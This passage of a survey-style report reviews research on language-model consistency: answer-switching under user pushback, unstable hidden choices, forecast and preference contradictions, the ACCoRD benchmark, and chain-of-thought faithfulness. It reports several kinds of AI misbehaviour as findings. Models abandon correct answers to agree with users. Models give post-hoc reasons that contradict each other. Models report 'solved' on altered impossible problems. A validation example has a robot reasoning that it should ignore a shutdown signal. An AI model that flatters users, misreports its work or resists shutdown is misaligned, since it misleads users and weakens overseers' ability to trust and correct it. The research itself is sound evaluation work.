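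### Disputing a correct answer

A user who objects puts more pressure on a model than an irrelevant sentence does. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order in the same conversation. The challenges contained no arguments and ranged from "Are you sure?" to insults, claims of expertise and the suggestion of a particular wrong answer.

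Most of the models stayed accurate when challenged. GPT-5.1 answered correctly in 98.9% of the follow-up replies, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, the non-reasoning baseline. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.9%) and Claude 4.5 (86.3%), did worse than the baseline. Claude 4.5 had the highest score before the challenges, at 94.9%.

These averages don't show how often a model switched to a wrong answer at least once. Claude 4.5 did so on 347 (52%) of the 664 questions it had first answered correctly. It often switched back, and on 94 questions it went back and forth repeatedly. GPT-OSS-120B switched to a wrong answer on only 30 of 621 questions (5%). Claude's high starting score meant that it was challenged on more of the difficult questions, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Grok-4.1 started at 92.4% and still averaged 97.1% under challenge.

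In one example, Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet. When told that most people disagreed, it changed its answer to Venus and cited the supposed consensus as its reason. In another, Grok-4.1 said that the skin is the largest organ of the human body. When the user suggested the liver, the model agreed, reinterpreting the question as one about internal organs to make the wrong answer fit.

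Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity". These labels mostly reflect which message came before the model changed its answer, so they are weak evidence of what happened inside the model. Three of the eight messages also count towards social conformity, while only one counts towards "suggestion hijacking", in which the model adopts a wrong answer proposed by the user. That one message accounts for 155 failures, while the three social messages average about 112.

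The models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to the words of their answers, only weakly predicted which correct answers would change. The least confident third changed in 9.3% of cases and the most confident third in 6.2%. The researchers also tried adding confidence scores to the conversation with GPT-5.1, a method that had helped older models. Adding measured scores made no useful difference, and adding random numbers worked slightly better.

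This experiment changes more than the form of the question, because it adds the information that most people disagree. That is weak evidence against an answer and might make a careful reasoner slightly less sure, but it does not justify calling Venus the Red Planet. The experiment also had no control conversation in which the user only asked for the answer again, so chance may account for some of the changed answers.

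### Hidden choices in guessing games

A model can also give consistent answers without having settled on anything. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of Twenty Questions. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten things such as animals, and another tried to identify it by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, the researchers asked the first model what it had chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that the question didn't become part of the game.

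GPT-4o's stated choice changed after 43% of the turns in the number game and 23% in the game with things. It changed at least once in every game. Yet a model judge found no contradictions among GPT-4o's answers to the other player. Nobody will notice a model switching from a polar bear to a panda if every answer so far is true of both animals.

The model probably changed its choice because it never wrote the choice down in the conversation. Luo and colleagues report that choices stayed the same when the conversation stated them. Their question may also have prompted the model to make a new choice each time instead of revealing an existing one. In that case, the model had no earlier choice to forget, but its answers still didn't reflect a stable commitment.

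The effect of reasoning varied by model and game. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of change from 38% to 54% in the number game and lowered it from 38% to 27% in the game with things. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate fell from 100% to 71% with numbers and rose from 12% to 33% with things. The researchers could not set the temperature to zero for some of the reasoning versions, including Claude's, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

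Training experiments on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, also showed a difference between hidden stability and visible consistency. Training the model to keep its first choice cut the rate at which it changed that choice from 37% to 14%, but its answers still contradicted one another in every game. Training it to reproduce its replies about the secret choice reduced contradictions to 14% of games but left the rate of changed choices at 32%.

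### Misreadings and awkward questions

Some apparent contradictions may come from ambiguous English. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "must", for example that if Savir must be at the party, he is probably there. Where possible, they turned reasoning off or used its lowest setting, so the results describe quick answers.

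One negated version of the same questions asked whether it was "incorrect" or "invalid" to draw the conclusion, and another asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". The two versions are logically equivalent, but average accuracy was 52.3% on the first and 33.6% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

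In ordinary speech, someone who answers "Yes" to "Is it not correct that he is probably there?" usually means that he probably is there. That is the right conclusion, but the answer key requires "No". The model may therefore have made the correct inference and interpreted the question as most people would. A full-sentence answer would have made its meaning clear.

The double negations in CRTBench raise the same difficulty. A reader who takes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" as a request for agreement might answer "No", meaning that the ground is wet, and the answer key counts this as an error. Some of the failures on double and nested negations may come from this misreading, although the capital letters make it less likely. The misreading cannot explain the failures on contrapositives like the one about rain, where the rewriting changes the rule and leaves the final question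 as plain as before.

Ambiguity cannot explain all of the results in the study by Hasan and colleagues either. When the question contained no negation, only 10 of the 29 models scored above 50% on both valid and invalid inferences. Many of the others, especially the small ones, mostly gave the same answer whether or not the inference was valid. Changing the names or setting made little difference for most models. Moving the scene from a party to a meeting, for example, changed accuracy by a few points at most.

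Marking methods can also make consistent answers look inconsistent. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation between prompts to rigid marking, which rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The variation shrank considerably when a model marked the answers instead. CRTBench largely avoids this problem by allowing only three answers. Its marking program failed to read just five replies, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

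However, its questions are less natural than the ones people really ask. Hardly anyone would ask "Is the ground made wet?" Gu and Chen checked the families by hand and corrected mistakes, but no independent panel judged whether the wording was natural. They also write that stacked negations trouble models far more than people, though they did not give people the same test. The results are good evidence that models mishandle certain logical forms, but a poor guide to how often users will meet such errors, since that depends on how often people ask such questions.

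### Newer models and longer arguments

None of these experiments includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so only new tests can show which of these weaknesses remain. Those models probably do better on short logic questions, since GPT-5.4 at high effort already passed nearly all of CRTBench outside one category. But newer models have not always been more consistent. The older o4-mini beat GPT-5.4 on CRTBench overall, and GPT-5.2 gave in to users more than twice as often as GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest models in the study of probability words, fell from 78.1% to 20.8% when "incorrect" became "not correct".

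It is also uncertain how far the results apply to questions without an agreed answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reordering the options, relabelling them and paraphrasing the question strongly affected models' answers to surveys about values and politics. A model that is consistent on arithmetic might be much less consistent on such questions.

Long research arguments also differ from these tests in that they may restate a claim dozens of times, as a definition, a lemma, a contrapositive or a special case. Small chances of error add up over so many restatements, as they did over the 300 claims in the preface example, though errors within one argument are unlikely to be independent. In CRTBench the model answers each question without seeing the others, but a model writing a long argument can look back at earlier steps. This may help it catch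 a contradiction, or lead it to repeat an early mistake so that later steps agree with it. The guessing games suggest that an assumption the model never writes down may also change during the argument. Measuring how often any of this happens would require tests on complete arguments.

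## Tests on questions with no answer key

The idea of testing for consistency without an answer key comes from software engineering. Since the late 1990s, programmers have used "metamorphic testing" on programs whose correct output they don't know. A program that finds the shortest route between two towns, for example, should report the same distance in both directions if all the roads are two-way.

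In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to chess, forecasting and law. The error rates they reported are out of date, because the main language models they tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are several generations old. But later studies use much the same design and have the same problems with chance and ambiguous wording.

### Chess, forecasts and court cases

Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human even when it searches only 400 positions per evaluation, as it did in most of the tests. Besides rotating boards, the researchers swapped the two sides, so that White had Black's pieces and Black had White's. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, its evaluations of the two versions differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from real games. The researchers also tested positions with only one legal move. Playing that move cannot change either side's chances, but Leela's evaluation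 changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases. Stockfish, another chess program, failed some of the same checks.

Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines positions to find those with the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random search, but fewer small ones. Random testing may therefore miss the worst errors of a strong system.

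For forecasting, the team used 380 questions in 1,220 versions. They took 279 of the questions from the existing Autocast collection and created the rest partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. Some asked for a quantity in five years, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The models sometimes predicted that the record would get slower, which is impossible. The table gives the share of question sets with a "strong" violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale.

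| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the right direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a violation counts as strong when its score exceeds 0.2 and each test computes that score differently. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation is a gap of more than 20 percentage points. For the yearly forecasts, the score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow. Swapping two neighbouring years scores only 0.05, so a strong violation means that the order is badly wrong. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two products,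 so any gap above 0.04 is strong. Suppose a model gives A and B 50% each, A given B 60%, and B given A 70%. The products are 0.30 and 0.35, which counts as a strong violation. GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule may therefore be partly due to stricter scoring.

Chance explained only a small part of the failures. When the researchers repeated the identical question four times instead of wording it four ways, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

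One legal test used a small model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a random fact in a case seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions and only 7% of its "violation" predictions. Another test gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with better or worse versions of each. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version.

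Fluri and colleagues suggest that this rate was low because the records contained few facts, which made simple rules easy to apply. Even an unjust rule, such as refusing bail to everyone with a previous conviction, would pass this test.

### Linking forecasts to outcomes

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the events fell after the end of the models' training data, and the outcomes were known by September 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to nearly every question taken straight from them would be "yes". The researchers therefore had a model change key details, such as who was involved, to produce events that might not have happened.

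A program then combined these base questions into linked sets. One set asks whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will introduce a nationwide AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. The probability that both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Combining questions at random would produce odd ones, such as a question about the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, so a model rated how relevant 2,000 candidate combinations were, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule.

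The forecasters tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of the ten rules. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations, as measured by the arbitrage metric, tended to have worse Brier scores. The last column shows how often o1-mini exceeded the 0.01 threshold on sets from the forecasting sites.

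| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Violations by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
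| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| The same rule with a third event, C | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

Consistency on conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy. Most of the other correlations are unreliable because the plots cover so few forecasters. A correlation needs to reach about 0.53 with the 14 forecasters tested on questions from forecasting sites, or 0.58 with the 12 tested on news questions, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the two rules that multiply conditional probabilities reached this level on both sets of questions. Several forecasters were also the same model with a different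 prompt, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of different models would.

Better models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. To see how much this mattered, Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' error rates on MMLU, an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark, with their Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules. The frequentist metric had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. These results suggest that consistency provides some information about forecasting skill that a general benchmark does not, but the amount depends on how consistency is measured.

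There is also evidence that greater consistency does not always come with greater accuracy. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between consistency across wordings and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In their own work, correcting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy.

The questions that resolve by 2028 will allow a stricter test than the 2024 comparison, in which the researchers already had the outcomes when they analysed the forecasts. Researchers can record each model's contradictions on the newer questions now and check in 2028 whether the less consistent models were also less accurate.

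The last rule in the table, the law of total probability, is used in some proposals for safer AI. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the House, and gives the space industry a 20% chance of reaching $1 trillion in yearly revenue if they win and 10% if they don't. Its overall forecast for the industry should be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. Scientist AI, a system proposed by the AI safety organisation LawZero, could answer either directly or by averaging over possible explanations in this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a design in which training would penalise inconsistencies so that the two methods end up agreeing. Scientist AI's designers expect its direct predictions to be "potentially incoherent". Current frontier models are not trained this way.

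### Stock forecasts by 2026 models

Andrews and Sarkar tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on next-day stock returns. They used a computer to search all possible bets on the 14 forecasts for the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, instead of choosing a list of rules. This search finds any contradiction in the set. The profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the forecast that has to move furthest. A profit of 0.05 means that at least one forecast must move by 5 percentage points or more.

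The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The typical correction needed was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts and about 20 points for Mistral's. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more consistent than the newer and generally more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One reason may be that the researchers left each model on its default reasoning setting, so some may have reasoned more than others.

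More consistent models again tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between average profit and Brier score was 0.91 across the 15 models, although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The training data for some of the newer models may have included the actual returns, which could have improved their accuracy.

In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, contradictions were more common when questions covered two stocks or several days at once, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Naming the company also increased contradictions, and adding a news headline increased them more. Giving the model a list of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced them. But instructing the model to count those returns itself and use the proportions as a starting point made its forecasts much less consistent.

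Irrelevant remarks from the user could increase the inconsistency about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt optimistic, but even a mention of having had coffee made a measurable difference. A remark that only made the forecasts for the stock more optimistic should have raised the probability of a gain and lowered the probability of a loss by the same amount. A suggested figure of 70% could instead pull the forecasts for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, which would take their total above 100%.

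When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently make its forecasts consistent when the questions appear together, but people who ask about related events in separate conversations don't get this benefit.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, where nobody can yet check the answers. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the average for next-day forecasts. Contradictions did not keep growing as the date moved further away.

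### Inconsistent preferences

Many preferences have no answer key, but researchers can still check whether they are transitive. In what economists call a money pump, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with the same item and less money.

A model's choices vary from one run to the next, so researchers need a version of the rule that allows for chance. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Whether these choices count as consistent depends on the standard:

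- The weak utility model requires every choice to follow a single ranking at least half the time. These choices pass, with the ranking A, B, C.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two figures, here 80%. These choices fail.
- The high certainty model requires every choice to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. These choices fail here too.

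*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the weakest and strictest of these standards to seven moral principles by asking language models which of two violations is worse. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the middle standard because common statistical models of choice imply it. In those statistical models, the chooser has one stable set of values, and any apparent contradictions are due to random noise. The paper's test rejected this explanation for nearly all combinations of language model and dataset. One dataset, Moral Machine, is about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

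The result means that a single set of values plus noise is a poor description of the models' preferences. The paper found that several rankings predicted the choices better than one. The result does not show that the preferences usually go round in circles, since choices can fail the middle standard and still follow a ranking, as in the example. But a mixture of rankings can produce a circle even when each ranking is consistent. If a model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The same thing can happen with voters in an election, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox.

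### ACCoRD and conceptual questions

The benchmark ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) applies both the probability tests and the preference tests to conceptual questions. These questions rest on argument because nobody can verify the answers in practice. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, count the nature of free will as a conceptual question, but not whether a chemical causes cancer. Some subjects contain both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. For example, people can only argue about what makes a voting rule fair, but they can prove whether a particular list of requirements for voting rules contradicts itself.

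Cooper and colleagues introduced ACCoRD, a set of consistency checks, in August 2026. Each check tests whether answers from separate copies of a model obey a rule. The answers are either probabilities or an order of preference. A model wrote nearly 14,000 checks of 18 types, and an automated process filtered them. The researchers then reviewed some of the remaining checks by hand and approved 567, and only these count towards the published results.

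One rule is that P(A) can't be lower than P(A and B). For example, a model should not assign a higher probability to "moral facts exist and people can discover them" than to "moral facts exist."

Other standard rules carry over to conceptual questions in the same way, as these invented examples show:

- **Opposites:** a model that gives a 30% chance that free will is compatible with a fully determined world should give a 70% chance that it is not.
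- **Conditional probability:** if the chance that moral facts exist is 60%, and the chance that people can discover them if they exist is 50%, the chance of both is 30%.
- **Transitive preferences:** a model that considers approval voting fairer than ranked voting, and ranked voting fairer than a simple plurality, should not rank plurality above approval voting.

On ACCoRD's scale, 100 means perfect consistency and 0 corresponds to random guessing. The random-guessing baseline matters because a model can pass some checks by luck. For example, a model that chose P(A) and P(A and B) at random would make P(A) higher about half the time.

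As of August 2026, even the highest-scoring models were well below 100, although Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort. ACCoRD makes up a fifth of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, which has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. This rise is weak evidence about consistency, because the other four-fifths of the index could account for most of it. The researchers are very uncertain about when models will approach a perfect score on ACCoRD. The starting point for comparison is also uncertain, because GPT-4 declined to answer 18% of the items fully.

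### Different readings and unsettled opinions

Critics of such tests can object that a contradiction may arise because two copies of a model interpret a question differently, not because either reasons badly. One copy might take "conscious" to mean having feelings, and put the chance that some AI systems are conscious at 20%. Another might take it to mean being self-aware, and put the chance that some AI systems are conscious and deserve legal protection at 25%. Each answer could be sensible given that copy's definition. Such differences are more likely with philosophical terms than with a world record, which has an official definition.

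Checking reworded questions by hand reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fluri and colleagues did this and still warned that some pairs might plausibly describe different events. They also mention forecasts that influence what they predict. A published forecast of a shortage may come true because it makes people stock up, while a forecast of plenty might also have come true had it been published instead. Two copies of a model could then disagree without either being wrong.

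Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for inconsistency, because a probability can express it. A model that has no idea whether A is true can answer 50%, but it must then give A and B together no more than 50%. However, a model may be so unsure that anything from 20% to 60% seems reasonable. One copy might then give 30% for A, while another gives 40% for A and B together. Asking the same question several times would show how much the answers vary. On forecasts, this variation explained only a minority of the contradictions, but conceptual questions may be different.

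Cooper and colleagues' limited claim, that inconsistency is a reason not to trust the model's reasoning by default, holds up fairly well against the objection. A user who receives a figure of 40% needs to know that another copy of the model would not have given 25%, whatever the reason for the difference. The user doesn't know which question the model answered if the difference comes from an ambiguous term, and if it comes from the lack of a settled estimate, the figure is too precise.

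The objection is stronger when researchers use the score to measure how well a model reasons. The score doesn't separate misunderstood questions from poor reasoning, so clearer questions could improve it without making the model any better at philosophy. "By default" also allows for other evidence. An expert might read one of the model's arguments and find it sound even though the model's probabilities conflict.

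A high score also calls for caution. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks would not make a model trustworthy. On conceptual questions, no later outcome will reveal a mistake the model makes consistently.

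## Whether models agree with their own reasoning

The tests so far compare a model's answers with each other. Researchers can also compare an answer with the reasons the model wrote for it, or ask a model to judge its own argument. These comparisons matter for research, where readers need the argument as well as the conclusion.

### When the reasons and the answer disagree

Testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer requires an experiment. For example, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) added mistakes to the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. This requires running the model again, so it can't be done with a stored transcript alone.

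Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, asks a simpler question that a transcript can settle: does the answer follow from the reasoning as written? It doesn't matter whether the answer is correct, and a model may weigh several options before settling on one. Santano built the scanner for safety evaluations, where evaluators often treat reasoning text as evidence that a model considered the ethics of an action. The scanner is a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which looks for six kinds of mismatch in this order:

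| Mismatch | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text never engages with the question |
| Contradictory reasoning | The text argues for incompatible conclusions |
| Apparent confusion | The text is incoherent and leads nowhere |
| Reasoning reversal | The text concludes one thing and the answer another |
| Reasoning abandonment | The text raises points that the answer ignores |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The text is too thin to have produced the answer |

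To validate the scanner, Santano took transcripts from one safety evaluation and edited many by hand to create mismatches. In one, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but the edited answer accepts the shutdown. On the full set of 60 transcripts, the scanner had a precision of 96% (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 71% (the share of mismatches it found). It labeled none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning as contradictory. It correctly passed all 15 consistent transcripts, but with so few, a scanner that wrongly flags 18% of consistent transcripts would still pass them all about one time in twenty.

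Santano then scanned new transcripts from three models. On 100 open-ended ethical questions, the scanner flagged about 1% of the transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's own situation, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 12% to 17% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 2% to 7%. Gemini's rate reached 26% on one set.

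Most of the flags were for missing or cursory reasoning, so these rates greatly overstate how often a model contradicted itself. Some of DeepSeek's transcripts contained no reasoning. For example, when asked whether it could carry over a chess strategy from one conversation to another, it answered only "No", and the scanner counted this as a mismatch. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may leave out the steps that led to the answer. In one transcript, the summary ended with the conclusion that a piece of text probably came from an evaluation, but Gemini then chose "pretraining". This looks like a real reversal, but the full reasoning might include another change of mind before the answer.

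The evidence from newer models is clearer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was impossible because the researchers had changed a value or an assumption. The model had to end its reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". In one impossible problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads would raise the left end by 3.49 mm, but the gauge reading given in the problem shows it sinking by 2.84 mm. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".

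Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected problem instead. A person reading the whole reply would see the warning, but software that reads only the status would miss it. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, the older Claude Sonnet 5 made a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30.

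The choice of labels also mattered. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

A model can also write reasons that fit each of its answers but contradict each other. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this with 4,834 pairs of questions about facts such as dates, sizes and locations. In one pair, the first question is whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and the second is whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota, so exactly one answer should be "yes". The researchers mostly chose obscure people, places and works. They asked each question ten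 times and told the models to reason step by step.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no", reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often also answered "no", saying that places on different continents cannot be compared in that way. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

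To exclude occasional slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that group of questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

The table gives the share of unfaithful pairs for each model. The figures 1,024 and 64,000 are limits on the length of the reasoning text, in tokens (words or pieces of words).

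| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
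| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with the higher limit. It declined to answer for lack of information less often, and sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguous questions and judged 2% of them ambiguous, which is higher than the rates for nine of the 16 model versions. Ambiguous pairs don't always lead to contradictory answers, but they could account for some of the few cases found in the best models.

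Not all the pairs show that the model decided first and found reasons afterwards. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and the model could then reach its answer by reasoning from those facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across eight models), the only problem was that the model changed a fact, for instance by giving two release dates for the same film. In about 18%, it kept the facts and changed the argument, which differences in recall cannot explain. The researchers also found that the models' internal activity partly revealed the lean towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

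All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The low rates of the best ones suggest that such failures are now rare on simple factual comparisons, but related tests show that 2026 models still contradict themselves on other tasks. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), changing the order of two options changed GPT-5.6 Terra's answer in 12% to 19% of cases, Qwen3.7-max's in 14% to 24%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 28% to 45%, depending on the condition. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they include answers that changed by chance.

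More reasoning does not always remove such conflicts. *Hob-VL* (2026) used pairs of yes/no questions about images, where both questions in a pair had the same correct answer. With reasoning turned on, the model GLM answered both questions correctly in 45% of pairs, up from 39%, but it also gave conflicting answers in 36%, up from 19%. Both shares could rise because GLM got both questions wrong in far fewer pairs.

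### Models as judges of their own work

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution where a, b and c are also positive whole numbers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. In a new conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

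*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured agreement between the two roles in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received a benchmark question, named the concept behind it, and followed an instruction to produce something, such as an example of the concept or a correct answer with a faulty explanation. The same model then judged whether the result matched the instruction. The study covered 491 concepts and 3,951 trials across 12 tests. The table gives the rate of agreement for six of the tests, where guessing would give 50%.

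| What the model had to produce | Agreement |
|---|---|
| An example with at least one false attribute | 96% |
| A valid example of a concept | 94% |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% |
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 83% |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 79% |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% |

Newer models did not always agree with themselves more often than older ones. When the answer was correct but the reasoning was wrong, GPT-4o agreed with itself every time and GPT-5 only 47% of the time.

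Disagreement could come from an error in either writing or judging. When a model accepts an explanation it was supposed to leave incomplete, it may have overlooked the gap, or it may have written a complete explanation by mistake and judged it correctly. High agreement is also ambiguous, because "yes" counted as agreement in all ten tests with a yes/no verdict, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score on them. The study acknowledges that it cannot fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

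This may help explain the study's most surprising result. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a collection of medical errors confirmed by doctors, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, agreement on a concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made on that concept. Leaving out the test of incomplete reasoning substantially weakened the association across models.

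### Flawed arguments with correct answers

The generator-evaluator tests have no independent record of whether an argument is sound. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, created one by damaging the arguments in correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems while keeping the right answers. They produced 1,001 flawed solutions by shuffling the steps, removing an essential step, deleting a necessary fact from the question, or having a model write a circular argument. A model that only solves the problem and compares answers will miss all of these flaws.

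Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as a rejection. Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people in the United States with at least a secondary education.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | At least 94.7% correct | 80.8% correct |
| Give full marks to a correct solution | At least 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Reject a solution with a wrong answer | At least 97.4% | 80.3% |
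| Reject a flawed argument with a correct answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On the last task, OpenAI's o1 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. People scored about 6 points lower at catching these flaws than at solving the problems, while even Fable 5 scored more than 11 points lower.

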